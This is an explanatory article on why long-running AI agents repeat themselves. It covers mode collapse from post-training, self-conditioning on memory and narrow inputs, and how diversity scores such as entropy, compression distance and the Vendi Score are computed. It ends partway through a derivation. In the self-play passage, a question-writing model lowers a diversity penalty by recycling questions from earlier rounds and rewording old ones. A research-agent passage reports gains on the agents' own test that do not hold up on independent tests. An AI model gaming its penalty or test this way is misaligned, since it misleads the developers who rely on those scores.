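# Can more varied inputs stop an AI agent from repeating itself?

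## What does it mean for an agent's output to become repetitive?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads something and then writes or acts, and the software stores part of the result. Such agents draft blog posts, run shops and search for better algorithms, some of them for weeks. As they run, many return to the same topics and phrasings and the same few ideas.

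Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes an experiment in which the startup, which lets AI agents run small businesses, gave four models a radio station each and $20 to start. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best DJ of the four, warm and natural. After 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with ironically chosen pop songs. Its use of the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" later rose from 80 times a day to 229. The phrase appeared in 99 percent of broadcasts for 84 days in a row, and every segment followed one template. The station under xAI's Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days. The GPT station had the same starting prompt and showed no such decline.

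This fault differs from what engineers usually mean by an agent stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) deals with the usual kind, in which an agent keeps calling its model or its tools because no limit on turns, time or money covers the loop. The Gemini station was supposed to keep going, but each day's broadcast added too little to the last.

### The agent loop

Two lines of notation are enough to describe such an agent.

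```
y_t ~ P( · | s, M_t, x_t )
M_(t+1) = M_t + what the software keeps of y_t and x_t
```

Here s stands for the fixed instructions, M_t for the memory at step t, x_t for the outside input at that step, and y_t for the model's output. P is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and the tilde means that y_t is one sample from P.

The model's context is the text it is given when it writes y_t. A context has a maximum length, so it cannot hold everything a long-running agent has done. Software therefore stores earlier text, called the agent's memory, and puts some of it back into the context later. Retrieval is the process of choosing which stored passages to put back, usually by searching for those most relevant to the current step. *Memory as Asset* (2026) recounts that early agents had no lasting memory, so nothing they learned on one task carried over to the next.

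*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a fuller version of the loop, in which memory holds not just the agent's own actions but also the observations that follow them. An article that an agent reads on Monday can therefore still shape Friday's post through notes stored in memory, which makes it harder to tell what happens once an input stops.

The variables stand for different things in different systems. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built an agent with almost no x_t. It had no task, each cycle's closing note became the next cycle's prompt, and the only outside text was an operator's reply when the agent asked for one. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied agents that work on one hard problem for hours or days. They split the memory into a workspace W, which holds the files the agent has produced, and a chat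 history C, which holds its conversation so far. This let them wipe C and keep W.

### Where the sameness might come from

Each term on the right of the first line, apart from the instructions, is a suspect.

Repetition can come from P, the model itself. In post-training, which follows the initial learning from text, developers train the model on example answers and reward it for the kind of answer people rate highly. This can cause mode collapse, where the model puts most of its probability on a few answers even though many would be acceptable. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) cites studies that found such narrowing in political opinions, creative writing and code. An agent built on such a model would return to the same few answers regardless of what was in its memory.

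Szeider's task-free agents fit this account, up to a point. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. In all three runs, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 set up projects and carried them out, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature. Nobody had assigned a subject, so these preferences presumably came from the models, though the experiment doesn't show whether they arose in post-training or earlier. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, at 0.2 or below, and that alone makes reruns more alike. Low temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and still followed a different pattern in each of its three runs.

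The next possible cause of repetition is the memory, M_t. Once y_t has gone into memory, the model writes its next output from a context that already contains its own subject and style, and a model trained to continue text will tend to continue those too. This is called self-conditioning. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds in a closed loop, with no topic and nothing to read except their own past conversation. New words kept appearing, but the meanings stayed close to where the conversation had begun. The output of a single model reading only its own text also shifted in meaning at first, then shifted more slowly. Cai and colleagues instead removed part of the memory. Wiping the chat history at intervals, while leaving the files in place and adding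 nothing new from outside, raised the average score over 11 tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Memory can also help an agent avoid repeating itself. Alien Brain Trust's *Building in Public* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a small company's blog posts every Saturday. Three weeks in a row, it produced a post arguing that prompt injection is the SQL injection of the AI era. The agent repeated itself because it had too little access to its own output: its check for duplicates covered files on the local machine but not the drafts still waiting for approval.

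The remaining possible cause is the outside material, x_t. If it is narrow, or if many agents read the same material, their outputs may converge even when nothing is wrong with the model or the memory. *Killing the Quiet Slop*, by a developer writing as kody-w, describes a small example from a simulated network of agents with different personalities. When fewer than five posts appeared in a day, the software set a "mood" variable to "quiet". Of the last 50 posts, 32 percent were about silence and quiet networks, and the developer traced them all to that one word. This is an informal diagnosis of a hobby project, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

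These possible causes can also combine, and may have done so in the radio experiment. The station run by Claude Haiku 4.5 fixated on the victim of a shooting by US immigration agents and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs thinks the choice of event was "probably arbitrary", and that different news would have led to the same behaviour around a different issue. If so, the input supplied the topic, while the tendency to fixate came from the model, the memory or both.

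### The same as what?

An agent's output can be repetitive in at least three ways: it can resemble the agent's own earlier output, the output of other runs of the same agent, or the output of different agents. It can be repetitive in one of these ways but not another. For example, if four agents each publish one post a day, each agent's posts could differ from its own earlier posts but resemble the other agents' posts.

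| Agent | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bees | bridges | taxes | chess |
| B | chess | bees | bridges | taxes |
| C | bees | bees | bees | bees |
| D | taxes | taxes | taxes | taxes |

A never repeats a subject, so someone who follows only A has no complaint, but someone who also follows B gets everything twice. C and D each repeat themselves enough to soon bore a subscriber, though they have nothing in common with each other.

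*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose proposals narrowed over time. Over 500 rounds, the agent proposed changes to a machine-learning program and kept those that raised a test score. It edited different lines of code throughout, but the number of distinct kinds of idea among its recent proposals fell by 50 to 70 percent.

Independent runs of an agent differ from one another in some experiments and resemble one another in others. Cai and colleagues started eight runs of one agent on one programming problem, from the same empty workspace. Each run tended to stay within one family of solutions, which they call an idea basin, but the runs did not all settle in the same one. Their map of the submissions shows five basins, and the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. The map relies on a language model's judgments of which programs take similar approaches,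 so its borders are approximate. These runs are like C and D in the table. The conversations that Kong and colleagues recorded were narrow within each run and also similar across runs. One possible reason for the difference is that a hard problem offers many workable starting points and an early choice is hard to abandon once it is written into the files, whereas a conversation about nothing in particular has little to push it away from the model's defaults. Neither experiment tested this.

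Different agents can produce similar output even when different companies built their models. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a metaphor involving time, and all three defaulted to rivers. Neuroscience News reports that a study in PNAS Nexus found similar sameness in creative tasks across Gemini, GPT and Llama models. Jain and colleagues distinguish sameness within a model from sameness between models. For sameness within a model, they compare several answers to one prompt. This resembles comparing separate runs of an agent, and it doesn't capture what happens over the course of a single run.

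The distinction matters for fixing repetition, because giving A and B the same good reading list might make each of them more varied but the pair more alike. It also determines what an evaluator has to examine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand research ideas can each count as novel against the published literature and still come from a handful of templates, which scoring each idea separately cannot detect.

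### When sameness is wanted

Some repetition is useful. A shop's agent should tell a customer who asks about refunds on Friday the same policy it told a customer on Monday. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran found that when a model's output is less varied than its training data, the effect can be good or bad. Models write efficient code more often, but they also write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra likewise argues that the value of variation depends on whether the task's purpose is factual accuracy, usefulness to a user, fair representation of society or safety.

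Jain and colleagues start from functional diversity, which is whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different. They sort tasks into eight categories by what would make two answers meaningfully different.

| Kind of task | Example | What should differ between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
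| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The option picked |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method, never the result |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and the like |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

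The categories seem to match what people notice unprompted. In a small study, 11 people who had the taxonomy's definitions and 11 who didn't judged the same pairs of answers, and the two groups largely agreed (a correlation of 0.90). The study excluded the mathematical problems because the raters lacked the training to judge them.

Methods for increasing variety work poorly when they ignore the category of the prompt. Jain and colleagues drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. On questions with one correct answer, raising the temperature or asking in general terms for "different" answers produced about two distinct answers on average, so at least one was wrong. On mathematical problems, the general request did not produce different methods. Their alternative first classifies the prompt, then asks for the kind of variety suited to that category. With this approach, GPT-4o,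 Claude and Gemini kept to one answer where only one was right, and the mathematical problems yielded two or three distinct methods. The approach depends on classifying the prompt correctly, which the commercial models did about 85 percent of the time and the smaller open models about half the time.

The taxonomy classifies single requests, but the work of an agent that runs for weeks falls into several categories. A radio host, for example, should state the facts of a news story consistently but introduce each song differently. A message that is right once can also become a fault when it is repeated a thousand times, and the weather presumably changed during the 84 days.

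Repetition is hardest to judge in research agents, because a search should narrow once it has found something good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), ten teams of agents looked for training methods to correct faults in AI models. Most settled on a single mechanism partway through, but three kept exploring to the end. On average, the score reached about 0.8 of its final value in the first quarter of a run, so the later, narrower phase still helped. Two signs suggest that a search is stuck rather than converging. The first is that its gains do not hold up on other tests. By round 300, the improvements that He and colleagues' agents measured on their own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times the improvements on independent tests. The second is that a fresh run of the same agent does much better with a different idea, as happened to Cai and colleagues.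 Brainstorming and open-ended writing have no such score, but the case for variety is simpler there, because someone who asks for eleven ideas gains nothing from an eleventh that restates the first.

### The information diet

An agent's information diet is the outside material it reads while it runs, such as web pages, papers, feeds and messages from people, but not its own past output. In the notation of the loop, the diet is the series x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. The agents that Kong and colleagues studied had no diet. The research agents received test scores, which come from outside but mostly show which of an agent's ideas worked, without supplying new ones. A diet can be large but narrow, as it may be for agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of what an agent reads is written by models like its own.

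An obvious thing to try on an agent that repeats itself is broader reading. This might repair the fault, so that the output stays varied after the added reading stops, or only compensate for it, so that the variety lasts only while the reading continues. It might also mask the fault by raising a diversity score while the output stays repetitive in the ways that matter.

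## How is sameness measured, and what do the scores miss?

A diversity score reduces a set of texts to one number, so it leaves out most of what a reader would notice. An agent that makes the same argument every week in new words will score high if the measure counts distinct words, but low if it counts distinct arguments. So whether broader reading seems to help an agent depends partly on the choice of score.

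### Words and phrases

The cheapest scores need no AI model. Some count the different words in an agent's output, or the different n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of AI agents that comment on posts, uses token entropy. It pools everything an agent has written and takes p(w), the share of the total that each word or piece of a word makes up:

```
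H = − Σ p(w) log2 p(w)
```

The result is in bits. An agent that always wrote the same word would score 0, and one that used eight words equally often would score 3, because 2³ is 8.

Other scores compare texts in pairs. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short phrases two texts share, and ROUGE-L, from research on summaries, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. *Interaction Theater* also uses file compression. A compressor saves space by storing a repeated passage only once, so two near-copies joined together take up little more room than one. With C for compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is:

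```
NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max(C(x), C(y))
```

If two comments compress to 100 bytes each, the distance between them is 0.05 when they compress to 105 bytes together and 0.95 when they compress to 195. The study averages this distance over 30 random pairs of one agent's comments, and a result near 0 means the agent is filling in a template.

Scores like these would probably have caught the Gemini radio station, with its catchphrase and fixed segments. They do much worse with an agent that rephrases itself. In the closed loops that Kong and colleagues ran, vocabulary kept growing while the meanings stayed narrow. Length is another problem. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mind the Gap* that n-gram counts can overestimate variety in a set containing long texts with many unique words, and underestimate it for short, repetitive texts. If an agent writes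 longer posts once it has more to read, its score can change for that reason alone.

### Distance in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Embedding distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity.

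This lets researchers follow an agent over time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) used such measures to compare agents on Moltbook with people on Reddit, applying the same formulas to both. The agents covered a much narrower range than the people. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance among its own posts fell by about 0.013 a week, and its distance from other agents by about 0.002.

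A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas usually score. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Part of its evidence was that answers to the same question often had a cosine similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) objects that any two answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. It examined pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to identify ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded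 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

When an agent gets more varied inputs, a new topic changes the score far more than a new idea about an old topic. An agent that switches from reading about bees to reading mixed news will score as much more diverse, even if it draws the same lesson from every story.

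### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as new. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make this judgment. The model agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the other 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71 percent according to an appendix. The benchmark's score, distinct_k, is the number of different answers among k samples. Out of ten samples, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76, though both models are now old.

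A bad answer raises distinct_k as much as a good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second score, which also takes account of quality:

```
utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i
```

Here u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The number p, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer. Ten copies of an answer rated 8 score 1.8, while ten different answers rated 2 score 2.0. The smallest model in the test, Llama 3.2 1B, produced the largest number of distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

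The model produced each of these samples without seeing its earlier answers. When the researchers left the earlier answers in the context and asked for a different one each time, three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. So a low distinct_k may not apply to an agent that can see its past output.

Another weakness of counting groups is that a group with one member counts as much as a group with a hundred. Entropy corrects for this if p is the share of outputs in each group instead of the share of each word. When the groups are subjects, this is called topic entropy. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of groups, which is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy.

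The measured variety of a set of responses depends on how one counts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. There were 37 different comparisons, but a river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses, and the effective number of comparisons, which gives rare ones less weight, was 6.2. Some responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and excluding those responses lowered the effective number to 1.9.

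An effective number also needs a baseline. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's figure by the figure for the people it is meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the people do. On opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model varied more than human programmers.

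### The Vendi Score

Counting ideas requires someone to decide where one idea ends and the next begins. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), works from degrees of similarity instead. For N texts, one fills in a table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by N. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix are numbers that describe how the collection spreads over independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares and take their entropy:

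```
Vendi = exp( − Σ λ_i ln λ_i )
```

The score runs from 1, when all the texts are the same, to N, when they have nothing in common. Suppose that two of three texts are identical and the third is unrelated:

```
         | 1/3  1/3   0  |
K / 3 =  | 1/3  1/3   0  |      eigenvalues: 2/3, 1/3, 0
         |  0    0   1/3 |
```

The entropy is (2/3) ln(3/2) + (1/3) ln 3, or about 0.64, and the score is 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct texts makes up two-thirds of the collection.

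| Three texts | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All unrelated | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Three ideas, every pair at similarity 0.7 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.89 |

The last row uses the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas on one prompt. Three good answers that share only the question get the same score as two identical answers plus an unrelated one. The Vendi Score depends heavily on the similarity measure, which the user chooses. Peeperkorn and colleagues, for example, calculate it once from n-grams, to measure variety of wording, and once from embeddings, to measure variety of meaning.

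*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that weight common and rare items differently. The version of infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. It gives 1.5 for the two identical texts and the unrelated one. Versions of small order respond more to rare items. An agent that often repeats one phrase but occasionally says something original could therefore score low at infinite order and high at small orders.

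### Variety from the model and variety from the input

None of these totals shows where the variety came from. Let X be the source an agent has just read and Y what it then writes. The total splits exactly into two parts:

```
H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)
```

H(Y) is the entropy of all the outputs pooled together, which measures across-input diversity. H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the outputs when the input is fixed, which measures within-input diversity. The mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much of the outputs' variety comes from the input.

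Suppose an agent reads one of four equally likely articles. Each article can lead to two equally likely posts, and no two articles lead to the same post. That makes eight possible posts, or 3 bits of entropy. Once the article is known, two posts remain possible, or 1 bit, so the articles account for the other 2 bits. If a model instead writes one of the same two posts with equal probability, whatever it has read, the total is 1 bit, all of it from the model.

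With eight articles instead of four, the total for the responsive agent rises to 1 + 3 = 4 bits, while the total for the unresponsive one stays at 1. More varied inputs mainly raise I(X;Y), and only to the extent that the agent has in-context steerability, meaning that its output changes faithfully when the material in its context changes. They can also reduce H(Y|X). If each new article is so detailed that it allows only one post, eight of them give 0 + 3 = 3 bits, the same total as four looser articles. If the agent then had to work from the same detailed article every day, it would write the same post each time, whereas a looser article allowed two different posts.

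Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, show how easily a pooled score misses this. They compared two sets of images of dogs and birds from the image generator DALL·E 3. In one set, similar prompts had produced many different breeds. In the other, varied prompts had put the same dog and the same bird into different scenes. The ordinary Vendi Score rated the second set as more diverse, although the generator itself had contributed less. Their alternative needs a similarity table for the outputs, K_Y, and another for the inputs, K_X:

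```
Conditional Vendi = exp( H(K_Y ∘ K_X / n) − H(K_X / n) )
```

H is the entropy of the eigenvalues, n is the number of outputs, and the small circle means multiplying the tables entry by entry. Two outputs count as alike only if their inputs were alike too, and the subtraction removes the variety of the inputs. The ordinary Vendi Score equals this conditional score times a factor for the input's contribution, which in the example with eight posts gives 8 = 2 × 4. The method suits agents because it doesn't require running the same prompt several times, and a working agent rarely reads the same thing twice. But it needs a lot of data, and Jalali and colleagues had to simplify the calculation to get stable estimates from samples of a practical size.

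### Higher scores without more ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors in several differently worded ways. One prompt, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled responses from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is related to the Vendi Score and estimates how many directions the embeddings spread in. The effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but the share that it could not classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent.

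Some of those responses may be subtle and others meaningless, but a measure of spread doesn't distinguish between them. N-gram novelty, the share of phrases in a text that don't occur in a model's training data, has the same problem, though researchers have used it to measure creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues point out that creative text must also make sense. They collected 7,542 judgments from 26 expert writers to see how n-gram novelty relates to creativity. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* combines phrase novelty with a quality score using their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18.

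A single score can also merge trends that run in opposite directions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 25 properties of answers separately, including word overlap, grammar, length, use of lists and stock phrases. Eight people first rated 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and a day later for meaning and form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form. With the same embedding model, the correlation with meaning rose to 0.61 when the researchers matched each sentence to its closest counterpart in the other answer. Two explanations of a "linear graph" had an embedding similarity of 0.85, even though they gave incompatible definitions and looked nothing alike on the page. Across a larger set of 500 pairs, embedding similarity was almost unrelated to similarity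 in length (0.08). Length therefore seems to affect embeddings much less than it affects n-gram counts, but readers do notice it.

Qiu and colleagues then compared five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between models fell by 10 percent when measured with embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6 percent when answers were matched sentence by sentence. The models became more alike in whether they used lists, but much less alike in whether they closed with a stock offer of further help. Answers from a single model also became less varied on 17 of the 22 properties where that variation changed significantly. The models differed in size and design from year to year, so the comparison can't show why these changes happened. It does show that models can be converging on one score and diverging on another for the same set of answers.

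*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a score improving while the sameness got worse. It studied self-play training, in which one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions and another, the Solver, learns by answering them. An earlier system, R-Zero, penalised the Challenger for questions worded like others in the same batch. The penalty fell from round to round, as if the questions were becoming more varied. But when GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar old ones, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent.

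Li and colleagues found two faults in the penalty. It covered only the current batch, so the Challenger could go back to questions from earlier rounds, which they call the local diversity illusion. It also compared the wording of questions rather than the skills they exercised, which they call the surface diversity illusion. For example, one question asked for the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5, and another asked the same with 5, 7 and 11, which takes the same skill to solve.

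One system translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits produces nearly the same program as one about cars and motorcycles. It then compares the program's embedding with those of all earlier questions, using the highest similarity to detect direct repeats and the average similarity to detect a drift back toward familiar kinds of questions.

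These measures improved the training. With Qwen3-4B, the Solver's average on mathematics tests climbed for five rounds to 52.6, while under R-Zero it fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five. The new system reached only 49.6 without the comparison to earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison by skill. The duplicate rates are less certain because GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the rise in those rates is more informative than their level.

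Few of an agent's outputs can be translated into Python, but a language model can label other kinds of structure. *DraMaze* (2026) had a model write 40-episode drama scripts and asked another model which events moved the plot forward in similar ways. These plot mechanisms generally became less varied after episode 20, as measured by entropy, which a count of characters or settings could not have revealed.

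### A minimal set of measurements

One set of labels is enough to tell repetition within a run from resemblance between runs or between agents, provided that the labels describe ideas and not wording. With several agents, several runs of each and an equal number of labelled outputs from every run, the total entropy splits in the same way as before:

```
H(Y) = H(Y | agent, run) + I(Y ; run | agent) + I(Y ; agent)
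```

| What the output resembles | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier output | H(Y \| agent, run) is low, or falls from week to week |
| Other runs of the same agent | I(Y ; run \| agent) is close to 0 |
| Other agents | I(Y ; agent) is close to 0 |

The four imaginary agents that each published one post a day show how this works. A and B each cover four subjects, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. Their pooled posts also have an entropy of 2 bits, so the difference between the two agents is 0. C and D each have an entropy of 0, and the difference between them is 1 bit. Comparing A and B day by day would have shown no overlap, because B takes up each subject a day after A, so outputs need to be compared over a whole week or month.

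Two agents that have each produced only a few outputs can seem different just because neither has had many chances to repeat the other. Shuffling the agents' names among the outputs and recalculating the difference shows how large it would be by chance alone.

To measure what the inputs contribute, an evaluator has to give every run the same sources on the same schedule. Otherwise, differences caused by what the runs read would look like differences between the runs themselves. At a few points, the evaluator should also copy the agent with its memory and give every copy the same source. The variety among the copies' outputs is H(Y|X) at that moment. Repeating this test after the added reading has stopped would show whether any of the gain remains.

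Researchers also have to check quality and report how many outputs make no sense, rather than count nonsense as new ideas. People should do at least part of the labelling. Schaeffer and colleagues note that language models used as judges rate text more highly when it resembles their own. They also note that nobody has yet validated an automatic measure of sameness in meaning against human judgment at the scale at which researchers now use such measures.

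## How does training make a model favour the same answers?

Post-training mainly affects within-input diversity, H(Y|X), which is the model's own share of an agent's variety.

A base model is a language model that has only been through the initial training on text. Developers usually train it further in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from such pairs to predict what raters like, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Some developers add reinforcement learning on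 tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

### The objective and its solution

Training on rewards usually has two aims. The model should earn a high reward, but it should also stay close to the base model so that it keeps writing coherent text. Let x be everything in the model's context, memory included, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y. With r(x,y) for the reward, the objective is:

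```
maximise   E[ r(x,y) ] − (1/β) KL( π || π_base )
```

E is the average over the model's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_base) over those answers. It is 0 when the model matches the base model and grows as the two move apart. The number β sets how much the reward counts against this penalty. (Many papers use the letter β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) The best possible model under this objective is:

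```
π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp( β r(x,y) ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = (1/β)(ln π* − ln π_base + ln Z), and put that back into the objective. The base model's terms cancel, leaving:

```
objective = (1/β) ln Z(x) − (1/β) KL( π || π* )
```

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Training on rewards therefore pulls the model toward a fixed target, π*, and how varied the model's answers can be depends on how varied that target is.

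For two answers A and B to the same input, Z cancels:

```
π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [ π_base(A|x) / π_base(B|x) ] × exp( β [ r(x,A) − r(x,B) ] )
```

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give A or B, and raters slightly prefer A, so A's reward is 0.5 higher. With β at 4, the ratio of A to B after training becomes e², or about 7.4 to 1. With β at 10, it becomes e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Effective number of answers |
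|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward) | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.04 |

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards, so a mild preference can turn into near certainty. Settings used in practice can be far more extreme than those in the table. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a commonly used penalty weight of 0.001, or a β of 1,000. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the worse one.

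*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer with some probability in the base model keeps some probability in π*, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion holds only if collapse means that every answer but the favoured one has disappeared. With β at 10, an agent that wrote one post a day would choose B about once in five months, and its readers would reasonably call it repetitive.

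### What a new input changes

Each training run has one value of β, so the same sharpening applies at every input x. Suppose an agent is equally likely to read an article about bees or one about bridges, and for either article the base model is equally likely to draw a practical lesson or tell an odd anecdote. The four possible posts have 2 bits of entropy, one from the choice of article and one from the model. Training with β at 4 and a reward 0.5 higher for the lesson in both cases reduces the model's contribution from 1 bit to 0.53, and the total to 1.53.

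With eight articles instead of two, the inputs would contribute 3 bits, but the model would still contribute 0.53, because each new article would change the subject and leave the chance of a practical lesson at 88 percent. A new input changes which answers are most likely without making the probabilities more even.

There are exceptions, because the difference in reward between answers can depend on the input. Where raters have no favourite among the answers, the reward doesn't push the model towards any of them, and an agent that read such material would vary more. But if post-training has also made the model less steerable in context, new material shifts its most likely answers less than it should.

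### The objective as the cause

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the training objective. In their view, a model that lost its variety in training may have solved the stated problem correctly, and more computing power or better data would not have helped. The exponential term dominates the relative probabilities of answers with different rewards. But if A and B have equal rewards and the base model gives A four times as often, π* also gives A four times as often, whatever β is.

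A rarer answer can overtake a more common one if its reward is higher. In one of the paper's small simulations, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely in the base model as an answer with a reward of 1. By the formula, the preference should switch at a β of about 7.6, and in the simulation it switched somewhere between 6.7 and 10.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the problem to the divergence, KL(π || π*), which they argue is "mode-seeking". It penalises a model heavily for giving answers that the target almost never gives, but much less for leaving out some that the target gives often, so the model could settle on one peak of the target and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data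 with two humps. A language model can represent both humps, so if training ran to completion and only one was left, the target had only one. Actual training runs stop well before completion, so both explanations remain possible.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the target alone doesn't explain why a trained model favours the same answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the base model already favoured. But under the formula, equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. Unless the base model almost never chose 2, training reduced the variety of answers more than its target required.

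Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that concerns the path of training instead of its end point. They leave out the penalty and follow the probabilities p as the model learns:

```
d/dt ln( p_A / p_B ) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B
```

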